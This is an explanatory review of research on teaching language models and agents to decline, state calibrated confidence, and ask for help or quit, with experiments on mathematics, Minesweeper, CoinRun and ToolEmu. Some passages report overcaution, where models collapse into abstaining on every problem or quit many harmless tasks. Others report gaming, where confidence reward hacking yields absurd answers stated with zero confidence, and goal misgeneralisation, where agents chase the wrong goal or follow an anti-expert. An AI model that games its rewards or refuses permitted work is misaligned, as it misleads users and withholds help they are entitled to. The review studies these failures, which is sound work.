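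This still depends on the model sometimes succeeding during training. In SafeMaze with c = 0.8, runs that sampled 16 or 32 attempts per update still collapsed, and only those that sampled 64 kept some successes. Kang and colleagues' models learned to decline selectively under an ordinary policy-gradient method, perhaps because they already gave a mix of right answers and abstentions before that training began.

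The logarithms also change what the model should do on hard problems. Suppose it has a fixed 5% chance of solving a problem, c is 0.8, and it can choose only how often to try. It would maximise average reward by never trying, but to maximise the new objective it should try (1 − c)/(1 − 0.05) = 21% of the time, which makes 20% of its responses wrong. The method therefore produces some errors that the stated rewards would not justify, so that the model can continue to learn.

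### Declining hard mathematics problems

The main language-model experiment trained Qwen3-4B-Base on a large set of mathematics problems, without labels showing which ones were too hard for it. Each problem ended with one of five instructions about caution, each with its own value of c. The instruction for c = 0 was to be very optimistic and always attempt an answer, while the one for c = 0.8 was to be careful and avoid guessing.

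On AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, the most cautious instruction reduced the error rate from 79.1% to 8.9%, while the success rate fell by only 3.1 percentage points. If the model never declined at c = 0, it went from about 21 right and 79 wrong answers per 100 attempts to about 18 right, 9 wrong and 73 declined. About two-thirds of the answers it still gave were right, up from about a fifth. If it had declined as often but at random, it would have kept only about 6 of its 21 right answers.

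This is strong evidence that the model could recognise most of its failures on such problems. The benefit is so large partly because a small model fails most AIME problems, so it rarely loses a right answer by declining. GracefulRL also achieved more successes at a given error rate than training a model to state a numerical confidence and applying a threshold to it.

With c = 0.4, the smaller Qwen3-1.7B-Base ended up abstaining on every training problem when trained with ordinary policy gradient. When trained with GracefulRL, it reached 21% success with 58% abstention. Tying the fallback reward to the model's current success rate did not reliably help. The 4B model trained this way at first abstained about 30% of the time, then abruptly almost stopped abstaining.

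The model's written reasoning often included a reason for declining. In a problem about marbles in an urn, its algebra required two whole numbers to have a product of 5/3. It wrote that this was impossible, failed to find the mistake, and answered "I don't know". Noticing a contradiction in its own working is different from recognising that a question concerns something it never learned.

### Tests outside mathematics

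The researchers also trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to play Minesweeper on a 6 × 6 board with six hidden mines. Each turn, the model chose a square to reveal. Hitting a mine or making an invalid move counted as an error, uncovering all 30 safe squares as a success, and running out of turns as a fallback. They trained the model with a limit of eight turns and tested it on 500 new puzzles with a limit of twelve.

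| Training | Success | Error | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for success only | 67.4% | 17.0% | 15.6% |
| GracefulRL, c = 0.25 | 66.0% | 13.4% | 20.6% |
| GracefulRL, c = 0.5 | 77.4% | 6.0% | 16.6% |
| GracefulRL, c = 0.75 | 73.6% | 5.6% | 20.8% |
| Ordinary policy gradient, c = 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

At c = 0.5, the model won more games and made fewer errors. Arora and colleagues suggest that rewarding safe play led the model to positions that were easier to win from, though each setting had only one training run. The model rewarded only for success made many of its errors late in the game. With few turns left, a risky move might still win, while a safe move that left the puzzle unfinished earned no reward.

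The fallback was unusually simple, since the model could use up a turn without risk by revealing a square that was already open. Every board could also be solved by logic alone, so the model never had to guess. And it played the game it had trained on, with a longer limit, so these results are weak evidence about transfer to new tasks.

AbstentionBench offers a real test of transfer. Arora and colleagues gave the mathematics-trained 4B model 8,220 of its questions, on subjects including medicine, history and moral dilemmas. About 45% of the questions were unanswerable. They measured F1, which combines the benchmark's precision (P) and recall (R) in one number:

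F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Average F1 rose from 0.472 at c = 0.2 to 0.677 at c = 0.8. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, an ordinary instruction-tuned model of the same size, scored 0.590. The instructions about caution therefore still affected the model's behaviour outside mathematics. The researchers call this "hints of generalization".

A model can earn a fairly high F1 on this mix of questions by declining indiscriminately. If we pool all the questions, a model that declined half of them at random would score about 0.47, and one that declined every question would score 0.62. Most of the rise from 0.472 to 0.677 could therefore have come from declining more often, without any improvement in choosing which questions to decline. This comparison is rough because the published scores are averages over datasets.

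The comparison with the instruction-tuned model is also uneven. The researchers prompted the GracefulRL model to reply "I don't know" if it was not confident, and used a program to count exact matches of that phrase. They marked the instruction-tuned model's answers with the benchmark's own language-model judge. Some of the difference could come from the prompt or the marking.

The benchmark puts GracefulRL at a disadvantage because it counts any refusal of an answerable question as a mistake, even if the question was too hard for the model and its answer would have been wrong. The effect of the caution instructions also varied between datasets. Separating transfer from a general tendency to decline would require precision and recall for each dataset, and results for the original model under the same prompt. Arora and colleagues list generalisation to unseen tasks as an open question and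 did not test coding agents or long tasks.

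## Does calibration training carry over to new tasks?

Training a model to say "I don't know" either fixes when it declines or limits it to a few levels of caution. If the model states a numerical confidence instead, each user can choose how high it must be before they accept an answer. But the number only helps with unfamiliar questions if the confidence training carries over to them. In Kadavath and colleagues' early test, the ability to rank questions by the chance of a correct answer carried over from trivia to other tasks better than calibration did.

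### A reward for honest confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, introduced a method called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The model reasons about a question, answers it, writes an analysis of how sure it should be, and states a confidence q between 0 and 1. Its reward is

R = z − (q − z)²

Here z is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The first term is the usual reward for correctness, and the second subtracts the squared error of the stated confidence, which is the Brier score for a single answer.

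Suppose the model's true chance of being right is 60%. If it states 0.9, it earns 1 − 0.01 = 0.99 when it is right and −0.81 when it is wrong, for an average of

0.6 × 0.99 − 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.27

If it states 0.6, it earns 0.84 when it is right and −0.36 when it is wrong, for an average of

0.6 × 0.84 − 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.36

Exaggerating therefore lowers the model's average reward by 0.09, the square of the 0.3 by which it exaggerated. Stating 0.3 would lower it by the same amount. If the true chance is p and the model states q, its average reward is p² − (q − p)², which is highest when q = p. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if honest probabilities get the best average score.

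The p² term also gives the model a reason to choose the answer most likely to be right. Squared error alone does not, because an honest answer at 60% confidence would average −0.24, while an absurd answer at 0% confidence would score 0. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls this confidence reward hacking and reports that it can happen on practical datasets. Adding a reward for correctness prevents it only if the squared error has no more weight than correctness. If the squared error had double the weight, an honest answer at 30% confidence would average 0.3 − 2 × 0.21 = −0.12, and the absurd answer would again score higher.

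### From one kind of question to another

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each of which requires combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed to answer. They then tested it on six other datasets covering trivia, obscure facts, common sense, graduate-level science, and school and competition mathematics.

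On HotpotQA, RLCR raised accuracy from 39.7% to 62.1% and AUROC from 0.54 to 0.69, and cut ECE from 0.53 to 0.03. On the six new datasets, it raised AUROC almost as much, from 0.54 to 0.68, but cut ECE only from 0.40 to 0.21. Accuracy there rose slightly, from 53.3% to 56.2%. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards only correct answers, raised ECE on the new datasets from 0.40 to 0.46. The RLCR model's confidences were also inconsistent on unfamiliar tasks, often adding up to more than 100% when it gave different answers to the same question in separate attempts.

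Most of the improvement came from the reward, not the written analysis. Without the analysis, the RLCR model's ECE on the new sets was 0.26. Asking the ordinary model to write an analysis reduced its ECE only from 0.46 to 0.39.

When the researchers trained on mathematics instead, AUROC on five non-mathematical sets rose only from 0.53 to 0.60, while ECE fell from 0.45 to 0.25. Starting with 500 example analyses of uncertainty improved these figures to 0.66 and 0.18, but it also lowered accuracy on the five sets to 43.8%, below the untrained model's 47.8%.

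### New subjects, formats and kinds of judgement

An earlier approach was to fine-tune on marked answers. In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) had small open models answer about 20,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, and marked the answers. They then fine-tuned a copy of each model to judge whether an answer was right, and used the probability it gave to "yes" as the confidence. The original model still wrote the answers. About 1,000 marked answers were enough to outperform prompting.

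The researchers tested three kinds of transfer:

- The training data had almost no questions about the social sciences, but the confidence estimates worked about as well there as in other subjects.
- Estimates trained on multiple-choice questions also worked on open-ended ones, and vice versa, though the first direction was harder.
- The fine-tuned copies gave lower confidence to answers to unanswerable questions than prompting did.

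A model could do some of this by learning which topics tend to produce mistakes. To test this, Kapoor and colleagues replaced the answers in the training data with incorrect ones but kept the original marks, so only the question could help predict the mark. Models trained this way did about as well as a probe, but clearly worse than models trained on the real answers. The confidence estimates therefore depended partly on the kind of question and partly on the answer itself.

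The confidence estimates depended less on which model had answered. Mistral 7B learned to predict LLaMA 2 7B's mistakes better than LLaMA 2 7B learned to predict its own. This differs from Kadavath and colleagues' finding that each model was somewhat better at predicting its own success. It also means that a model can produce good confidence estimates by judging answers well, without recognising gaps in its own knowledge.

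Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models*, trained models to state their confidence. They sampled several answers to each question and measured how often the model gave its most common answer. If a model gave the same answer eight times out of ten, and answers that consistent were right 70% of the time, it would learn to state a confidence of about 70%. The training questions covered academic subjects, school mathematics and trivia, and the new test questions covered common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), medicine (MetaMedQA) and law (LegalBench).

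For GPT-4.1 mini, average AUROC on the three new sets rose from 0.65 to 0.70 and average ECE fell from 0.22 to 0.19, while accuracy hardly changed. The change in ECE varied widely between sets, with a fall from 0.33 to 0.20 on law but a rise from 0.10 to 0.18 on common misconceptions, although the study does not mark the rise as statistically significant.

The researchers also trained models to choose which of two questions they were more likely to get right. Training only on these comparisons did not improve GPT-4.1 mini's stated confidence on the three new sets, where its AUROC went from 0.67, 0.71 and 0.58 to 0.63, 0.69 and 0.58. Training only on stated confidence did not reliably improve comparisons either, though the model got better at choosing between medical questions. If a model had one general sense of its own uncertainty, training in either kind of judgement should improve the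 other.

Training on stated confidence and comparisons together worked best for stated confidence, with an average AUROC of 0.74 and an average ECE of 0.14. It also improved Llama 3.1 70B's stated confidence, but not its comparisons. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that models learn the two judgements as separate routines and that training on both encourages some sharing between them.

### From mathematics to facts

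Mathematics is convenient for this training because a program can check the answers, so it matters whether models trained on it are also well calibrated on factual questions. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained two Cohere models on 30,000 problems with numerical answers. The models state their confidence before reasoning and again after answering, and each number has its own target. If a model solves a problem in six of eight attempts, the target for the first number is 0.75 in all eight. The target for the second is 1 in the six successful attempts and 0 in the other two.

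The researchers tested the second number on GPQA (graduate-level science), TriviaQA and SimpleQA (obscure facts). The last column gives the Brier score of a hypothetical model whose stated confidence on every question equals its accuracy on that test. This score is accuracy × (1 − accuracy).

| Model and test | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Brier score after training | Brier score of the constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
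| 7B, GPQA | 35.7% → 38.2% | 0.419 → 0.093 | 0.584 → 0.585 | 0.246 | 0.236 |
| 7B, TriviaQA | 62.9% → 63.0% | 0.276 → 0.082 | 0.763 → 0.809 | 0.173 | 0.233 |
| 7B, SimpleQA | 5.1% → 5.0% | 0.720 → 0.296 | 0.592 → 0.669 | 0.163 | 0.048 |
| 30B, GPQA | 54.0% → 58.0% | 0.248 → 0.025 | 0.626 → 0.731 | 0.205 | 0.244 |
| 30B, TriviaQA | 52.6% → 57.0% | 0.298 → 0.111 | 0.597 → 0.857 | 0.170 | 0.245 |
| 30B, SimpleQA | 3.6% → 4.9% | 0.887 → 0.399 | 0.583 → 0.673 | 0.214 | 0.047 |

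The 7B model's ECE on GPQA fell by more than three-quarters, but its AUROC did not change. The model became less confident but no better at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. The constant would have had a slightly better Brier score. The 30B model improved on both measures and beat the constant on GPQA and TriviaQA. Both models remained far too confident on SimpleQA, where the 7B model was right about 5% of the time and its ECE implies an average confidence of around 35%.

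The constant is a hard baseline to beat, because choosing the right value requires marked answers from the new test. RLCR is a fairer comparison. Finlay and colleagues trained the 7B model with RLCR on the same problems, and its AUROC across the three tests averaged 0.69, the same as with CALIBER. Its ECE averaged 0.29 with RLCR and 0.16 with CALIBER. So for the smaller model, the second confidence statement improved calibration but not ranking.

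When the researchers swapped the targets for the two statements, both models had higher ECE on all three new tests. On TriviaQA, the 30B model's ECE was 0.256 instead of 0.111. The researchers suggest that estimating in advance whether it can solve a problem trains the model to detect signs of difficulty that also appear outside mathematics, but they have not tested this directly.

*Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2026) introduces CoCal, which trains a small companion network to estimate confidence instead of training the language model to do so. The network learns to predict correctness from the activations that the model produces during reinforcement learning. It resembles a probe, but it has four layers and learns from answers at every stage of the model's training. CoCal does not change the confidence that the model states.

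The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and its companion on about 40,000 mathematics problems and tested them on five sets of factual questions. Accuracy on the factual questions was about 31% both before and after training. The original model's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.638 and an AUROC of 0.580. A companion trained on the success rate for each problem had an ECE of 0.104, and one trained on whether each answer was right had an AUROC of 0.726. RLCR, trained on the same problems, had an ECE of 0.354 and an AUROC of 0.666.

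However, agreement among several sampled answers, which needed no confidence training, ranked the answers slightly better than the companion did, with an AUROC of 0.739. The companion was better calibrated, as the agreement method had an ECE of 0.322. It was also faster because it needs only one answer to each question.

In this comparison, RLCR also reduced accuracy on mathematics to 53.9%, compared with 63.8% for the model that CoCal used. Studies by Damani and colleagues and by Finlay and colleagues found that RLCR lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, so the large drop may be specific to this set-up.

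### Confidence that bunches on a few values

Reinforcement learning can reward a model only for the confidence values it states, and most models use very few different values. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled ten responses per mathematics question from three models. Fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 0.5, and the stated values clustered around the same few high numbers whether the answers were right or wrong.

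Training has little effect on values that a model rarely states. The push towards a value equals its current probability times the difference between the average reward for stating it and the model's overall average reward. Suppose a model is right 40% of the time on some kind of question, but states 95% in 99 of every 100 responses and 40% in the other. Counting only squared error, the average reward is −0.24 for stating 40% and −0.54 for stating 95%. The push towards 40% is about 0.01 × 0.30 = 0.003. If the model stated each value half the time, the push would be about 0.076, or 25 times as strong. Arora and colleagues' models had a similar problem when they stopped attempting hard tasks and so could no longer learn to solve them.

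When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, its ECE fell during training but its AUROC did not rise. The model shifted between a few common confidence values, which improved its calibration on average but did not separate right answers from wrong ones. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder set of mathematics problems than on an easier set, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

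Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The researchers sample 50 answers to each question and set the target confidence for each answer halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the answer's mark, which is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If 20 of the 50 answers are right, the success rate is 0.4, so the target is 0.7 for a right answer and 0.2 for a wrong one. They select equal numbers of examples for each target value, so training covers the whole range of confidence. The model learns to give wrong answers low confidence without learning to imitate their reasoning.

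CalibSFT alone reduced average ECE on eight non-mathematical datasets from 0.469 to 0.255, but also reduced AUROC from 0.657 to 0.612. CalibSFT followed by RLCR lowered ECE to 0.182 and raised AUROC to 0.713, compared with 0.312 and 0.694 for RLCR alone. CalibSFT also improved both measures with four other reinforcement-learning methods.

### Too few failures to learn from

Calibration training needs wrong answers, and capable models give fewer of them on the questions available for training. A confidence predictor trained almost entirely on correct answers may learn to predict success on every question. Writing new questions that are hard enough can be expensive. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* puts the cost of GPQA at about $120,000, or roughly $300 for each of its 398 questions.

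The same work proposes making a model fail on easy questions. The researchers damage a copy of the model, either by training it to do worse on a set of easy science questions (unlearning) or by randomly switching off parts of its attention layers (dropout). They train a probe on the copy's activations and then use it on the original model. The damage has to be mild, because the method works only if the artificial failures resemble real ones closely enough inside the network.

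They also must choose the amount of damage without using any hard questions. They pick the amount that makes the probe's predictions vary most on easy questions, because a probe that always predicts success has not learned to detect failure.

To test this, the researchers used 1,000 easy questions that a small model had already answered correctly. The three models tested, which had 8 to 14 billion parameters, answered more than 90% of them correctly. On GPQA and a hard academic exam, probes trained on the damaged copies were notably better calibrated than probes trained on the original models, and they did only slightly worse on easy questions. The researchers could check this result because GPQA is still hard for these models, but a developer with no questions left that were hard for their model could not do the same.

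The other studies obtained examples of failure in different ways. Damani and colleagues deleted the paragraphs that contained the answer, and Finlay and colleagues used problems that a separate 8-billion-parameter model solved at most 70% of the time. Ni and colleagues kept the mistakes their model had made earlier in training. When they trained a companion only on answers from the finished model, with the same number of answers per question, its ECE on factual questions was 0.176 instead of 0.104. The earlier mistakes may have helped, though the finished model's answers also differed in other ways.

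### Better recognition or lower confidence?

The table compares the results, with accuracy, AUROC and ECE averaged over the new tasks before and after training. The last column gives ECE on the training task after training.

| Training | Trained on → tested on | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | ECE, training task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kapoor and colleagues, six models | 16 benchmarks → other subjects and formats, unanswerable questions | graphs only | graphs only | graphs only | graphs only |
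| RLCR, Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA → six sets | 53.3% → 56.2% | 0.54 → 0.68 | 0.40 → 0.21 | 0.03 |
| RLCR, Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics → five sets | 47.8% → 50.9% | 0.53 → 0.60 | 0.45 → 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Steyvers and colleagues, stated confidence only | Three subjects → misconceptions, medicine, law | little change | 0.65 → 0.70 | 0.22 → 0.19 | 0.06 |
| CALIBER, 7B | Mathematics → science and facts | 34.6% → 35.4% | 0.65 → 0.69 | 0.47 → 0.16 | 0.03 |
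| CALIBER, 30B | Mathematics → science and facts | 36.7% → 40.0% | 0.60 → 0.75 | 0.48 → 0.18 | 0.02 |
| CalibSFT alone, Qwen3-8B | Mathematics → eight sets | 45.4% → 46.4% | 0.66 → 0.61 | 0.47 → 0.25 | 0.14 |
| CalibSFT then RLCR, Qwen3-8B | Mathematics → eight sets | 45.4% → 45.7% | 0.66 → 0.71 | 0.47 → 0.18 | 0.09 |
| CoCal, Qwen3-8B (best of two versions) | Mathematics → factual questions | 31.2% → 31.1% | 0.58 → 0.73 | 0.64 → 0.10 | 0.10 |

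The rows use different models and tests, so they can't be used to rank the methods. In every row with figures, ECE fell on new tasks. It remained clearly higher there than on the training task in all of these rows except CoCal.

A lower ECE is weak evidence that a model recognises unfamiliar questions. Most of these models started out overconfident on the new tasks, so almost any training that made them less confident would have lowered their ECE. A developer can even choose a reward that deliberately lowers confidence. One of the rewards that Tan and colleagues analyse gives q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, where q is the model's stated confidence. If the true chance of being right is 60%, stating 90% instead of 60% lowers the model's expected reward by about 0.25, while stating 30% lowers it by only 0.08. Under RLCR, both mistakes lower it by 0.09.

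A task on which the model is already fairly well calibrated is a harder test. TruthfulQA was the closest to this in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment, and it was the only one of the three new sets on which ECE rose, meaning that the model's confidence estimates became less accurate. But AUROC also rose, from 0.67 to 0.73, so the model became better at ranking its answers by confidence.

The gains in AUROC show that training often did more than lower confidence uniformly, since subtracting the same amount from every confidence score leaves the ranking of answers unchanged. They don't show that a model is less confident when a whole task is unfamiliar, because AUROC within one test set compares only the answers in that set. Showing that would require average confidence to rise and fall with accuracy across tasks.

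CoCal provides some evidence that calibration training carries over to new tasks. The version trained on success rates had an average confidence of 59% on mathematics, where accuracy was 64%. It had never trained on marked factual answers, but on factual questions from SQuAD its average confidence was 35% and accuracy was 32%. Its confidence adjusted only partly on WebQuestions, where accuracy was about 25 points higher than on SQuAD but average confidence was only 9 points higher. The companion may also have responded to other differences between the tasks, such as the length of the answers.

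Wang and colleagues found that the correlation between average confidence and accuracy across their eight non-mathematical sets was 0.51 after RLCR and 0.73 when CalibSFT came first. The model had therefore learned something about which tasks were harder for it, though a correlation can be high even if confidence changes much less than accuracy does.

These tasks were not part of the calibration training, but the models may have seen them or similar material in pretraining. Many of the test sets are public and years old, and their subjects are common in ordinary text. Nearly all the questions also had short answers, such as a letter, number, name or phrase, that could be marked right or wrong. Kapoor and colleagues also tried some coding tasks, while Finlay and colleagues leave tool use and conversations over several turns to future work. A model that has learned to state 60% confidence in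 a trivia answer may not be able to give a suitable figure for a contract it has drafted, where some clauses may be sound and others not. An agent also has to judge its chances of success before it finishes the task, and researchers have begun to build separate calibrators for that.

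## Do agents notice when they should stop or ask?

Unlike a model answering a single question, an agent has to judge at every step whether to carry on, and small errors add up. Suppose an agent is 98% accurate and 98% confident at each step, and any mistake makes it fail the task. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated, but it completes only 36% of 50-step tasks (0.98⁵⁰). If its accuracy per step falls to 95% on unfamiliar tasks and its confidence stays the same, its expected calibration error is still only 0.03, but it now completes 8% of them. Real agents can repair some of their mistakes, which makes the drop less steep.

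Other mistakes are hard to undo. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to grant delivery access to Alice Smith. If the agent is unsure which Alice Smith the user means, it should say so before it unlocks the door.

An agent can also be wrong about its goal. It may then be rightly confident that each action will work, carry out every step well, and still do something nobody wanted. Much of the evidence on whether agents notice this comes from a video game called CoinRun.

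### Running past the coin

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left end of a level and has to jump over obstacles and avoid enemies to reach a coin, which is the only source of reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they then put the coin in random places, the agents still avoided enemies and crossed gaps, but they usually ran past the coin to the end of the level.

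The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, where an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. During training, "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward, so the agent could not learn from the training levels which one its developers wanted. The coffee robot had the same problem with the vase.

The score alone can hide this failure, because a coin is often in the agent's way. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way collected the coin in 59% of the new levels, only slightly more than a baseline agent's 55.5%. When the researchers watched the trained agent, it did not seek out the coin.

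Langosco and colleagues also tested whether the agent was aiming for the wall. They made the wall permeable, and the agent passed through and kept going right all 114 times it got there. The agent had two parts, an actor that chose its actions and a critic that estimated how much reward was still to come. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, with no discernible difference when a coin was visible. So the actor had learned to go right and the critic had learned to value the wall, but neither had learned to value the coin.

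More varied training helps a lot. Agents were much more likely to pursue the coin when just 2% of the training levels had it in a random place. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) found that training with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere in the level.

But developers can only vary the features they think of. In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, an agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. The training mazes do not determine whether colour or shape matters, so even a more skilled agent could not work out the right choice from them. It would have to recognise that its goal was ambiguous and ask.

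### When to ask an expert

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Danesh and colleagues (2024) let CoinRun agents ask for help. Plaut, who worked on the study, describes an unpublished follow-up by Czempin and colleagues (2026) in which the agent can ask for help at any step, and an expert then plays the rest of the level. The researchers compared rules for deciding when to ask.

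A rule for when to ask for help is useful only if it does better than asking at random. Suppose the agent averages 6 points alone and the expert averages 10. If the agent asks at the start of half the levels, chosen at random, the average is 8. A rule that gets a higher average with the same number of requests must be picking out levels where help is needed.

The two best rules were simple. Under one, the agent asks when the probability of its most likely action falls below a threshold. Under the other, it asks with a small fixed probability at every step. Two more sophisticated approaches, an ensemble of agents and support vector data description (SVDD), did not beat asking at random at the start of a level. SVDD is a standard novelty detector that learns a boundary around the training data and flags whatever falls outside it.

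The ensemble probably failed because every member had learned to go right, so the members had little to disagree about. Plaut suggests that the novelty detector failed because a small yellow object in a new place is a subtler change than researchers usually design such methods to detect. The change affects only a few pixels of the image.

The agent's internal representation may be no more useful, since Trinh and colleagues found signs that it did not include the coin at all. If so, a detector that reads the agent's activations gets no information about where the coin is. Image classifiers can similarly miss features that do not separate their training categories. Plaut's theorems about asking for help assume that an agent can measure how far a situation is from earlier ones, but in CoinRun the available measures missed the relevant difference, which was the coin's location.

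Trinh and colleagues also found that rules based on the agent's internal state led it to ask for help only after it had made a mistake. In the follow-up, a threshold on action probabilities was one of the best rules. The two results are consistent because late help is still useful in CoinRun, where the expert can go back for the coin.

### Why the time-based rule would not prevent harm

It may seem odd that asking with a fixed probability at every step beats asking at random at the start. The advantage comes from time. If the probability is q, the chance that the agent has asked within t steps is

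1 − (1 − q)ᵗ

Suppose q is 0.5%. On half the levels the coin is in the agent's path, and the agent finishes in 50 steps. On the other half it misses the coin, reaches the wall after 50 steps and stays there until the level times out after 500. It will ask for help on 22% of the first kind of level and 92% of the second, or 57% of levels overall. If it had instead asked at the start of a random 57% of levels, it would have got help on only 57% of the levels where it needed help.

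The rule therefore works because the agent has been playing for a long time without success, which is a fair reason to ask for help, and not because the agent recognises anything about the coin. Plaut points out that the rule works only because going to the wall is harmless in CoinRun. If touching the wall killed the agent, it would have asked for help in time on only 22% of the levels where it missed the coin. That is the same rate as on levels where it needed no help, so the rule would be no better than asking at random. Plaut suggests making the wall deadly in CoinRun to test other rules.

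DeepMind (2022) describes an agent whose wrong goal did harm. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in a certain order, and during training it could follow an expert that knew the order. When the researchers replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that instead and did not stop, even though it could observe that it was losing points. A time-based rule would have made it ask eventually, but it would have kept losing points until then.

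Evidence is also weak from tests in which the goal is clear and only the answer is in doubt. In *Using Tools From Animal Psychology to Measure Metacognition in Artificial Intelligence*, Voudouris, Voudouris and Cheke (2025) tested game-playing agents and vision-language models with a procedure that psychologists use with animals. The systems had to tell two stimuli apart. They received a reward for a right choice and a penalty for a wrong one, but they could also decline to choose. If uncertainty guided their behaviour, they would decline more often when the stimuli were more alike. The researchers found only "some limited evidence" of this.

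A rule can also catch most of the cases that need help but trigger many unnecessary requests. *INSIGHT* (2025) tested ways to decide when a robot should ask for help. The robots were controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn images and instructions into movements. One method used conformal prediction to set a threshold on entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads probability over possible tokens. It caught 82% of the cases in which the robot needed help, but only 32% of its requests were warranted. A small detector trained on detailed labels caught 78%, and 80% of its requests were warranted. With weaker labels, the detector caught only 19%. The test situations resembled the training data, so these results show how well each method works before any shift.

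### Giving language-model agents permission to quit

Language models are trained on a lot of text about what can go wrong, so an instruction may be enough to make them more cautious. GracefulRL trained models to use a fallback, but Bonagiri and colleagues changed only the prompt. They tested 12 models on the 144 tasks in ToolEmu, where a language model simulates tools such as bank accounts, health records and smart locks. Each task gives the agent a harmless request that leaves out something important, and the simulator creates situations where a careless agent is likely to cause harm.

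The researchers ran every task with the standard prompt alone and with each of two additions. The simple addition told the agent that it could quit at any time. The specified addition told it that it must quit if it could not rule out negative consequences, needed more information about the task or situation, or did not know enough to judge the risks. A researcher who had not seen ToolEmu wrote the specified addition, so that its wording would not be tailored to the test.

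Another language model, Qwen3 32B, scored each attempt from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. The simple addition raised average safety by 0.17 and lowered helpfulness by 0.01. The specified addition raised safety by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. The table shows the results of the specified addition for some of the models.

| Model | Tasks quit | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
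| Claude 4 Sonnet | 72% | 1.01 → 2.22 | 1.05 → 1.03 |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 0.89 → 1.87 | 1.16 → 0.85 |
| Qwen3 8B | 35% | 0.88 → 1.30 | 1.05 → 0.92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19% | 0.85 → 1.14 | 1.06 → 1.12 |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 1.78 → 2.11 | 1.96 → 1.91 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2% | 0.27 → 0.39 | 0.63 → 0.77 |

Bonagiri and colleagues conclude that agents have a "compulsion to act", which explicit instructions can overcome. Telling agents when to quit had much more effect than just permitting them to, which supports this conclusion. With permission alone, GPT-5 quit only one of 144 tasks.

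The averages across all 12 models make the trade-off between safety and helpfulness look better than it was for the models that responded most. Among the six proprietary models, safety rose by 0.64 on average and helpfulness fell by 0.10. Among the six open models, safety rose by only 0.15 and helpfulness rose by 0.04, so the average loss of helpfulness across all 12 was only 0.03. Most of the open models hardly ever quit, so quitting is unlikely to explain why they became more helpful.

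Part of the gain in safety may also have nothing to do with quitting. With the simple addition, Llama 3.3 70B did not quit a single task, yet its safety score rose by 0.10 and its helpfulness score by 0.11. Either the longer prompt changed how the model worked or the scores vary by about that much from run to run. The specified addition also mentions negative consequences and acting carefully, which could make an agent safer even if it never quits. The study had no control prompt that urged caution without mentioning quitting. Plaut acknowledges this and plans to add one.

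The largest safety gains are unlikely to disappear in a comparison with a control. Claude 4 Sonnet's safety score more than doubled, and the models that quit most often tended to gain most. GPT-5 was almost as safe as Claude 4 Sonnet but quit far fewer tasks, so the quit rate is a poor measure of how cautious a model is.

The small loss in helpfulness depends partly on how the evaluator scored quitting. Claude 4 Sonnet quit 104 of the 144 tasks. If those had all scored 0 for helpfulness, the model would have needed to average 3.7 on the other 40 to reach its overall score of 1.03, and the maximum is 3. The evaluator must therefore have given some credit for tasks the model quit, perhaps for work already done or a useful explanation. Most of the models also had little helpfulness to lose, because they scored only about 1 with the standard prompt.

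### Does the agent ask about what is missing?

ToolEmu also tests how agents handle incomplete instructions, because an agent that quits the delivery task and explains that it does not know which Alice Smith to admit is in effect asking the user which one. With the standard prompt, every model except GPT-5 scored low on safety when given such instructions, which suggests that most of these models filled the gaps with assumptions unless told not to.

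Ambiguity seems to be especially hard to notice. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, frontier models declined an instruction to a robot far less often when it could refer to more than one object than when the object was missing. An ambiguous instruction still leaves the model with at least one plausible action, which it doesn't have when the object is missing. The delivery task is ambiguous in the same way, because giving either Alice Smith access would seem to satisfy the request.

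ToolEmu cannot show whether an agent quits because it noticed that information was missing. All its instructions are incomplete, so an agent that quit every task that looked risky would get much the same safety score as one that noticed what was missing. Pairing each instruction with a complete version, as with the question about the dog's medicine, would distinguish these agents. It would also show how often agents ask needless questions, which matters more in everyday work than in a benchmark of hazardous tasks.

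### Predicting success before the end of a task

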